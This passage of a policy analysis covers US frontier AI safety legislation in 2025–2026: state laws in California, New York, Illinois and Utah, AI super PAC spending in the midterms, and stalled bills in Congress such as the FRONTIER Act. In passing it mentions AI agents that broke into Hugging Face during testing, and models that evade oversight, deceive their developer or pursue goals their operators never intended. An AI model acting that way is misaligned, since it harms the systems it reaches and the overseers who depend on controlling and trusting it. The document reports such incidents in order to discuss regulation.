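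Democrats may find that difficult. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want a ban on superintelligence, and Crowell & Moring list other supporters. Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming senator from Michigan, would also ban AI systems from designing more capable ones. Ro Khanna, a California representative, plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves in this way until federal safeguards are in place. The bill would include criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

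Other Democrats would let development continue under supervision. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and will enter the House in January, proposes independently verified safety standards, fines for breaking them, and whistleblower protections. Senator Mark Warner wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead model testing.

The two groups overlap on some duties. El-Sayed wants mandatory reports of security breaches. Senator Maria Cantwell wants developers to report serious incidents promptly, though her framework, as Crowell & Moring describe it, would not ban superintelligence. But if supporters of a ban refuse to vote for anything weaker, the Republicans needed to replace them would probably want a milder bill.

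### Campaign money

Both the industry and safety advocates spent heavily in 2026 through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants one national system of light regulation. Its backers include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided.

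| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million in support |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed federal spending records up to late October and found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, much of it on Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote his state's AI safety law.

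Bores lost his Democratic primary for Congress in June, although Public First had spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future had against him. NDTV Profit reports that the industry's victory mobilised safety advocates and angered OpenAI employees, and that Brockman then backed out of a planned $25 million donation.

Leading the Future lost most of its riskier races in November. Its biggest general-election bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate race. It spent more than $4.1 million on her, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that two Republican House candidates it had backed with over $500,000 each also lost, in Montana and North Carolina. Another group, Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against the Montana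 candidate and against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who also lost.

In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by 4 November. These results don't prove that voters were punishing candidates backed by the AI industry, because White's count includes cryptocurrency groups, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* attributes much of the Republican defeat to the cost of living and the war in Iran.

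Both AI networks supported candidates from both parties, which should slow AI donors from splitting along party lines. But UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that several Republicans backed by Public First lost, while its Democrats did better. Public First's winners included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Safety advocates will therefore have more allies in the new Congress, but mostly among Democrats, who already leaned their way.

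Campaign spending doesn't always determine a politician's position either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican. After becoming governor-elect, Donalds supported state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose.

### Agreement on disclosure, but not enforcement

Republicans and Democrats agree that the government should do something about AI, but only partly on what. Both parties have accepted information requirements more readily than formal regulation. In June the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Josh Hawley jointly asked data centres to disclose their energy use. Penta expects such alliances to break up easily once discussion turns to enforcement.

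Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of agreement "pseudo-consensus." They suggest that Democrats may accept a weak rule as a first step, or because nothing stronger can pass. Republicans may accept it because it costs companies little and implicitly approves the technology. The two sides then disagree over the next bill, as they did in Illinois after only two years.

Republicans and Democrats are most likely to agree on incident reports and published safety plans for frontier AI. Independent audits might also attract both parties, especially if private organisations carry them out, since many Republicans are reluctant to build up government expertise. Crowell & Moring count 11 cosponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act. Those members have accepted letting the government suspend models as part of a larger bill, but they are a small group in the House.

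## What do the state laws on frontier AI show?

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI safety laws. All three make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires outside audits. California's governor vetoed another bill that would have banned the release of dangerous models, and a Republican bill in Utah died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it.

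The Illinois vote is the most encouraging for sponsors in Congress, because most of the state's Republican legislators voted yes. But they had too few seats to block the bill, whereas Republicans in the US Senate will have enough in 2027 to sustain a filibuster.

### California's two attempts

Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model.

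Wiener had already compromised by replacing a proposed new state department, which would have enforced the rules, with a board inside an existing agency, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024, California Compute reports. Technology companies then lobbied intensely against it (Brice 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*).

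Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for how people would use the models. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom then asked a group of academics to study the subject. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Wiener added many of these ideas to SB 53, a bill already moving through the legislature, and narrowed it further before the final votes.

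| | SB 1047 | SB 53 before the last cuts | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test, besides computing power | Over $100 million to train | Over $100 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue for the main duties |
| Outside audits | Yes | From 2030 | No |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Who could update the definitions | A new state board | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from a state department |
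| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, or 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

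The duty to report incidents is also narrow. The last amendments limited several categories to incidents that cause actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, with no reported injuries, would probably not have to be reported unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His main objection to SB 1047 applies equally well to SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, so the veto message is a poor guide to what changed his mind. SB 53 left out the provisions of SB 1047 that would have cost developers the most, and it was based on a report he had commissioned. Either difference could explain why he signed it.

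Some technology companies also supported SB 53, which Gizmodo contrasts with their resistance in 2024. The main example was Anthropic, which is on the committee's list of supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and three other business groups said they would oppose it unless it was amended further. Those concessions were thus enough for a governor who had vetoed the earlier bill, even though much of the industry was still unhappy.

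Republican support for SB 53 seems to have fallen as its requirements grew. In May 2025 the California Senate passed the bill 37–0, and the yes votes recorded by the California Legislature (2025) include those of all ten Republican senators. At that point the bill dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 16 July, after Wiener had added the transparency rules, one Republican on the Assembly's privacy committee voted yes and three did not vote, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 53* (2025).

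FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) gives the final votes as 59–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate. At least two Republicans, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, voted yes in the Assembly. The Senate vote was close to the chamber's party split of 30 Democrats to 10 Republicans, which suggests that most Republican senators had changed their votes since May. The 37–0 vote does not show that Republicans approved of frontier AI regulation.

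### Audits in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, with a requirement for outside audits. Negotiators removed that requirement after months of talks heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025. Large developers must publish and follow safety plans, as in California, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). They must also report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

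Both states had therefore dropped audits from their laws by the time Illinois took up its own bill, SB 315. The bill used nearly the same definitions and thresholds as the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it also required audits. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins (2026) report that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

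The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety plan, so a developer with a weak plan could still pass. But an audit makes it harder to publish a plan and ignore it, and that was enough to make the provision controversial.

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. OpenAI said it wanted states to converge on a national standard for the most capable models, according to Shaw Local. Both companies already had to comply with California's law and would soon have to comply with New York's, so a similar third law would add little besides the audit. Their support shows they could tolerate this kind of audit. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a government agency judging whether their models are safe.

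Several trade groups disagreed. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents startups and small AI companies, called audits an expensive burden on firms with few or no lawyers. Such firms are far below the $500 million threshold, but Kudon answered that AI companies are growing so quickly that $500 million would soon be a modest amount, and that smaller firms building on large models might fall within the definitions. He also complained that Illinois was departing from the framework the industry had hoped all three states would share.

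TechNet, another technology trade group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without any national standards. Lawmakers could address that complaint more easily than Kudon's, because it was about how to run the audits rather than whether to have them.

### Why Illinois Republicans voted yes

The House passed SB 315 by 110–0 and the Senate by 52–5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). Democrats held 78 of the 118 House seats and 40 of the 59 Senate seats. Even if every Democrat voted yes, the numbers require:

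- at least 110 − 78 = 32 of the 40 House Republicans
- at least 52 − 40 = 12 of the 19 Republican senators

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Democrat who sponsored the bill, calls it bipartisan in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, and by that count it is.

The Republican senators' requests are the clearest sign of their motives. John Curran, their leader, complained in committee on 13 May that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Within a week the sponsors had amended the bill to say who could carry out an audit, what it had to cover and how to protect company secrets. They also delayed the audits until 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the act. Rewind 93.5 reports that the amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a group that favours regulation.

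The negotiation over SB 315 was ordinary coalition bargaining. The changes Republicans requested improved the audit rules or limited companies' legal exposure, and the bill kept its main duties. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic probably helped too, since it made the bill harder to describe as an attack on the industry. The bill also bars local governments from writing their own AI rules, which may have appealed to members worried about rules that differ from place to place.

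Illinois Republicans also had little to gain by opposing the bill. Democrats could pass it without them, so a Republican who disliked the audit rules could get more by helping to rewrite them. Frances Lee makes the same point about the years when Republicans had little hope of winning the US House. It is less clear what the Illinois Republicans would have done if their votes had decided the outcome.

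Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. Most Republican legislators in Illinois voted for it, although the Trump administration had opposed similar state rules.

### A Republican bill in Utah

Utah is the only case here where Republicans controlled the legislature. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, sponsored HB 286. It used the same 10^26 threshold as the other states and put its strictest requirements on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Those developers would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. Large chatbot services that children might use would also have needed a child protection plan.

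Utah's HB 286 cleared a state House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader, Kirk Cullimore Jr., that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), which takes the letter's wording from The Next Web, says the administration helped stop it.

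That is plausible, because the letter went to a leader who could influence the bill's future and offered no amendments that would have made it acceptable. But state senators may have had their own objections, and many bills die in a second chamber without federal pressure. The bill's quick progress through committee doesn't show that it had enough votes to pass the Senate.

In June, Fiefia beat sitting state senator Dan McCay in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The result shows that a Republican could clash with the White House over AI safety and still win a primary easily in a conservative state. Voters weren't necessarily rewarding him for the AI bill, since he had also passed a law letting people move their social media data to rival services, and primaries also depend on local loyalties and the incumbent's record. Republicans in Congress who are considering a safety bill might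 still find his win reassuring, although Trump could campaign against them much harder than he did against Fiefia.

### Which states write AI bills

There are too few frontier AI laws for a statistical comparison, but Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) studied state AI bills more generally in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, published by the Brookings Institution. They examined 385 bills on all kinds of AI, including deepfakes and chatbots, with at least one from every state. They compared the number of bills in each state with five features of that state: the age of its population, income per person, poverty, the governor's party and the party its voters usually favour.

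Their method, qualitative comparative analysis, looks for combinations of features that tend to go with an outcome, instead of estimating the effect of each feature separately. A measure called coverage shows how much of the outcome a combination accounts for. In its simplest form it is:

coverage = busy states with the combination ÷ all busy states

Legislators tended to introduce many AI bills in states with either a Democratic-leaning electorate and a younger population (coverage between 0.5 and 0.75) or high income and a Democratic governor. They tended to introduce few in states with a Republican-leaning electorate, or with an older population and either low incomes or a Republican governor. Denford and colleagues conclude that some states lack the money and staff to regulate AI, while others have both but are politically unwilling.

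California, New York and Illinois fit both of the busy combinations of features, so the study would have identified all three as likely leaders. It doesn't show which of their shared features mattered for frontier laws. Five features, each present or absent, give 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and with only 50 states, many combinations would describe one or two states or none.

The study also counts introduced bills, whether or not they passed, and trackers count them differently. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) counts 1,093 AI bills in the 2025 sessions. Utah, a fairly young and prosperous state, fits the idea that political opposition can stop a state with the means to act. But its HB 286 came from a Republican and passed its first committee easily, so the opposition wasn't simply Republicans disliking regulation.

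### Would Congress behave the same way?

One party held the governorship and both chambers in each of these four states. In most state chambers a simple majority can end debate, so the bills faced nothing like the US Senate's filibuster. Democrats held 75% of the seats in California's Senate and 68% in Illinois's, so they could have passed their laws even if ending debate had required 60% of the votes, as it does in the US Senate. Democrats will hold 56% of the seats there.

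The states also avoided the question that divides the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which is whether to override state laws. California and Illinois both stopped local governments from regulating frontier developers, apparently with little opposition. Congress, however, would be overriding states, which have laws to defend and allies in both parties. State legislators have already fought Trump's efforts to limit their AI rules.

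The three state laws impose narrower duties than many of the bills before Congress. None of them lets an official suspend a dangerous model, as the FRONTIER Act would. The closest equivalent, SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, was vetoed. The state laws therefore suggest that a federal law with safety plans, incident reports and perhaps audits could pass, but they offer little evidence about whether anything stronger could. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Capitol News Illinois that the Illinois rules could lead to stronger ones or become the long-term norm.

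Pritzker, quoted by Capitol News Illinois, blamed inaction in Washington on politicians who are "captive to special interests". Lobbying alone can't explain it, because Illinois passed its law over the objections of several trade groups. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sided with the opponents, and sponsors in Congress would be in a much weaker position if those companies turned against a stricter bill.

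All three state legislatures passed their laws without a disaster to prompt them, before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. In Illinois, Scott Wisor of Secure AI cited tests in which three leading developers had found that their own models could give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. Warnings of that kind were enough to pass a modest law in states where the majority already wanted one.

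## Why did the safety bills of 2025 and 2026 stall in Congress?

The Senate's main AI safety bill stalled in September 2026 because its negotiators had not agreed on how strict it should be. In the House, sponsors from both parties agreed on a text, but it never came to a vote. The approaching election left little time, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Congress passed a major energy bill within a month of it. Donald Trump's opposition and Democrats' hopes of a stronger bill in 2027 probably also made a compromise harder.

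### Earlier attempts in the Senate

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, formed a bipartisan working group of senators and held nine "AI Insight Forums", private sessions where technology executives and others spoke to senators. The group's 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

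No major law followed. According to Axios (2024), Schumer told the Senate in December 2024 that he and Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans had walked away after the elections. Schumer had an obvious reason to blame the other party. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) put part of the blame on him, arguing that without public hearings, neither journalists nor voters understood the proposals or why Congress needed to act. Public hearings might have helped, but private talks don't usually prevent a law. Hubert Humphrey and Everett Dirksen also negotiated their changes to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in private.

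Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted stricter rules than the working group did. In September 2023 they published a framework under which developers of the most capable models would need a licence from an independent body. Their narrower bill of September 2025 would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. A year later Hawley said the Trump administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it", Roll Call reported. The bill had not reached the Senate floor by then.

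### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. They released it as a discussion draft to get comments before introducing it. Two days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

The draft put its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describe what those companies would have to do:

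1. Publish a plan for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. The plan would have to cover how the company protects unreleased models from theft, responds to serious incidents, and handles the risks of using its own models internally, including a model that evades oversight.
2. Disclose, before releasing a new model, which risks the company assessed, what it found and what it did about them.
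3. Hire a licensed independent auditor every six months to check whether the company is following its plan. The auditor would have full access to records, staff and systems.

The draft defined catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. The model would have to contribute to the harm by helping to build a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack, or taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight.

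The House draft's enforcement rules were much tougher than the states'. Illinois will require one audit a year and allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The House draft required two audits a year and allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the federal standards.

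The draft would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation supervise the system. This small office in the Commerce Department already tests models with their developers' agreement. The draft would also have established the centre in law and given it $300 million over three years.

The transparency and audit rules would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date makes it easier to vote for untested rules. But it would have forced supporters to win 60 Senate votes again around 2029, and a developer that disliked the rules could have focused on defeating the renewal.

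Obernolte and Trahan added several measures that had little to do with catastrophic risk. The draft would have increased penalties for fraud committed with AI, paid for research on jobs, and supported AI teaching in schools. It would also have extended until 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking competition rules. Measures like these can attract members who care little about frontier models, but they can also attract new opponents. Objections to the government's cybersecurity agency had already held up a long extension of the information-sharing law.

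Groups that favour AI regulation, and would normally have supported a safety bill, attacked the draft because it would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop models. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against this restriction in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed its limits on states.

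She also risked a dispute with her own leaders. Broadband Breakfast reported that House Democratic leaders were building a separate party agenda on AI for the midterms. But they don't seem to have disowned her, since Hakeem Jeffries cited her work in September as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI.

### The FRONTIER Act

After the sponsors split the draft into separate bills, the House Science Committee approved its share in July. Saxena says the committee approved eleven bills but gives the same number as the total sent to all the committees, so the Science Committee's figure may be too high.

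Obernolte introduced the safety rules on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft, which may be why some accounts date it to June.

The bill's duties vary with the size of the developer. They include model cards (short public descriptions of a model's abilities and limits), risk plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Companies that only use other developers' AI would have the lightest duties.

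The June draft measured a developer's size by its revenue. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, said it would tie coverage to heavy investment in AI research and development. That would be an improvement, because a revenue test could miss a new company that spends billions training a powerful model before it has many customers.

The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk covers development and internal use as well as release, according to Crowell & Moring. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested at the time, so a power to block only a model's release would have come too late. But the Secretary probably could not have called that break-in an imminent catastrophe, so the emergency power might not have applied either.

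The FRONTIER Act began with five cosponsors, including Trahan and Franklin, and had 11 by 18 November. That is few, given how many members said they wanted action. On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Franklin is a Republican, so at most ten of the cosponsors were Democrats, and at least 97 of the 107 had not cosponsored the bill two months later. Many members never get round to cosponsoring bills they support, but these Democrats may also have disliked its limits on state laws.

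The bill is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which was chaired by Brett Guthrie, a Republican. In mid-September, Obernolte hoped the committee would hold a hearing in November and the House would vote in December. But in November, Trahan was rewriting the bill without Obernolte's agreement, and the House had not voted on it by 4 December.

### Three senators and an unpublished draft

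In the Senate, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had been working with Ted Cruz on a successor to their 2023 bill. Cruz had scheduled a committee markup, at which members amend and vote on a bill, before the August recess. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety bills.

Disagreements with Anthropic may also have contributed to the delay. The market news service Newsquawk (2026) summarized a report by the political newsletter Punchbowl, based on unnamed sources, that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill but that these disagreements put it on hold. The summary gives no details of the disagreements, so Anthropic could have wanted either a stronger or a weaker bill.

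The cancelled markup is evidence against the claim by LaCasse's sources that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was the main reason for the talks. The talks were already under way when Coxon announced his resignation in September, though his warning may have added urgency.

On 9 September, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, posted her concerns about the bill on X. The talks still seemed close to success on 10 September, when *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce the bill as early as the following week. By 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) was predicting a difficult path for the bill because of differences over how far it should go.

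The senators published no text, so almost everything known about the draft comes from unnamed people. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) based its account of the terms on Senate aides and lobbyists. The central idea was a duty of care requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could ask a company to prove that it was doing so and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

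Negotiators were also discussing whether to give the government the power to block the release of models it considered unsafe. Companies would be able to challenge a decision in federal court, but negotiators were still working out exactly how to divide power between the government and the courts.

The table compares this draft with the FRONTIER Act as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it.

| | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
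|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a risk plan and report incidents | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm |
| Who checks | Independent auditors | Government auditors |
| Power to stop a model | Emergency order if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Order to block release, which a company could challenge in court |
| State laws | No state rules on AI development for three years | No enforcement of state laws on certain risks |
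| Source of the terms | Introduced bill | Unnamed aides and lobbyists |

The Senate draft would probably have given the government more control, even though Republicans ran the Senate and two of the three negotiators were Republicans. A duty of care can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law. But the Commerce Department and the courts would have to decide what the duty required, and a developer couldn't be sure in advance that it had done enough. The Kids Online Safety Act had faced a similar argument over its duty of care.

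### What each side would not accept

The negotiators' public statements show some of their limits. Klobuchar said that any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Thune said Congress could guard against the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the AI race, which implies he would reject rules that slowed American companies.

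Cruz described the talks as covering catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, a narrower scope than many other members wanted. Sam Liccardo, for example, lists cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue goals their operators never intended. The 2026 incidents were of that kind, so a law limited to biological and nuclear threats might not have covered them.

Cantwell had commented on the bill but was not in the negotiations. She opposed a light-touch approach, wanted independent testing, and objected to overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Cruz wanted a bill that both parties could back, but Democrats on the committee might have been reluctant to support one that Cantwell opposed.

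Other Republicans doubted that Congress should set the rules. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax" but still wanted the industry to work out its own rules before Congress wrote some of them into law. Senators said that AI regulation hardly came up at the Republicans' policy lunch on 15 September, although newspapers were full of warnings from AI companies' leaders.

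According to Stan, the main fight was over who would run the safety tests. Members also disagreed about which department should be responsible. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Trahan preferred the Commerce Department because the public could see its work, and she feared that a security agency would keep the tests hidden. Both arrangements would put federal staff in charge of evaluating AI, so the choice of department seems easier to settle than whether the government should test models at all.

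On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that the talks had stopped. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the parties did not yet agree on the bill. He said any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

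### Did Congress run out of time?

Some senators blamed a lack of time. On 15 September, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, cited the tight schedule and other priorities. The next day, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut".

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask that day for his bill to pass by unanimous consent, a procedure that needs no debate but fails if one senator objects. The bill would have required a kill switch controlled by companies rather than the government. Kennedy was certain that a more ambitious AI bill could not pass before the midterms, and he thought it probably could not pass in the lame duck session either.

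A shortage of time does not easily explain the second half of his prediction. Congress returned in November with several weeks to work. If time had been the main obstacle, the Senate negotiators could have finished their bill then, as Cruz had suggested. By late November he was instead hoping that the parties would find common ground in the next Congress.

Congress passed another far-reaching bill during those weeks, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up approvals for projects on federal land, including data centres and renewable energy. Two Democratic and two Republican senators wrote it, and Crowell & Moring date its introduction to September, the month the AI talks broke down. The Senate voted 73–25 to advance it on 9 November and passed it 62–33 on 20 November. KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026) reports that the House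 passed it 249–176 on 1 December, with 46 Democrats in favour.

The energy bill shows that the lame duck session was long enough to pass a contested law. Environmental groups and many Indigenous organisations opposed it, and only 47 of its 62 yes votes in the Senate came from Republicans, so it needed Democratic votes to clear the filibuster. The comparison is imperfect because the bill loosened regulation and had Trump's support. Its sponsors also had a finished text before the election, while the AI negotiators did not.

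A lack of time explains even less of the delay in the House. Members could read the draft safety rules from 4 June, but the FRONTIER Act had not had a hearing by 17 September, 105 days later. The August recess took up some of that period, but the Science Committee approved its part of the package in July. Johnson, who had much influence over which bills reached the floor, argued on 15 September that AI companies could regulate themselves.

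### Disagreement, opposition and waiting

Disagreement over the bill's contents fits the timing of events in the Senate better than the other explanations. Cantwell objected before the talks appeared to be gaining momentum, the differences were public two days later, and Cruz cited the lack of agreement when the talks stopped. The disagreement also outlasted the election. On 4 December, AP reported that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation.

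But disagreement does not fully explain the stall, because negotiators can usually settle their differences if they want a law badly enough. It also does not explain why the FRONTIER Act had no hearing over the summer, when Obernolte and Trahan still both supported its text. Republican leaders' unwillingness to give the bill time seems more important in that case.

Trump's opposition may have weakened the incentive to reach a deal. On Monday 14 September he said the government already had enough power over AI companies, and Reuters took this to mean that he would not sign new rules. Trump's comments cannot have caused Cantwell's objections or the reports of disagreement, which came several days earlier. Thune continued to support a bill that Monday, and on Tuesday he said he was still working on it.

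The dates show that Trump's comments of 14 September did not start the trouble, but he could still have contributed to it. His dislike of AI regulation was well known before then, and Republican senators could have been cautious all along because they expected a veto, which would have given them little reason to accept an unpopular compromise.

Each party may also have hoped for better terms later. Schumer's account of how the talks collapsed in 2024 fits this explanation well. Republicans had just won the White House and the Senate, so they could expect more influence over an AI bill in January than they had in December. In 2026 Democrats could expect to gain influence by waiting. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported that Democrats were mostly shut out of digital policy while in the minority but were laying the groundwork for later.

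After the election, some Democrats did ask for more. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and add audits of systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Schumer's office promised comprehensive AI legislation in the new Congress. Both moves are reasonable for a party about to take control, and they don't prove that Democrats were deliberately delaying.

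The hope of better terms is a weaker explanation for what happened before the election. The 107 Democrats who wrote to Johnson on 16 September wanted an immediate vote. They may have expected him to refuse, which would have made the letter a safe way to pressure Republicans. But Klobuchar kept negotiating that month, and there is no direct evidence that she was holding out for a Democratic majority.

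Republicans had more reason to settle after they lost the election, because they were about to lose influence over the text. They still didn't reach an agreement in November, which suggests that they preferred no law to one that Democrats would accept. Waiting was also less risky for them because they would still have a president who could veto whatever the new majority passed.

The next Congress will remove one obstacle in the House. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to replace Guthrie as chair of Energy and Commerce, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). He could give the FRONTIER Act the hearing it did not get in the summer. Democrats would also have enough seats to pass Trahan's version in the House without Obernolte, but they would then lose the Republican best placed to help them find Senate votes.

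## Could federal safety rules be traded for limits on state laws?

Congress could probably trade federal safety rules for limits on state laws if the limits applied only to subjects the federal rules cover. Many AI developers want one national rule, and safety advocates want requirements that apply to developers in every state. But a deal has become harder to reach since the midterms. Lori Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand, removing most of what the industry would get in return.

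Trading federal safety rules for limits on state laws is the most discussed bargain on AI because only Congress can complete it. Advocates need Congress to get a national law, and companies would struggle to escape state laws by lobbying fifty legislatures one at a time. Chemical companies accepted stronger federal regulation in 2016 for much the same reason. The trade also lets members of Congress who dislike regulation present a safety law as a way to reduce the number of rules. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, who backed the June draft as an alternative to "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Scott Peters, a California Democrat, made nearly the same case for the FRONTIER Act in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

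### What there is to trade

Sponsors have five main choices when they write a preemption clause. A savings clause is a list of state laws that survive.

| Choice | What developers gain most from | What advocates and states gain most from |
|---|---|---|
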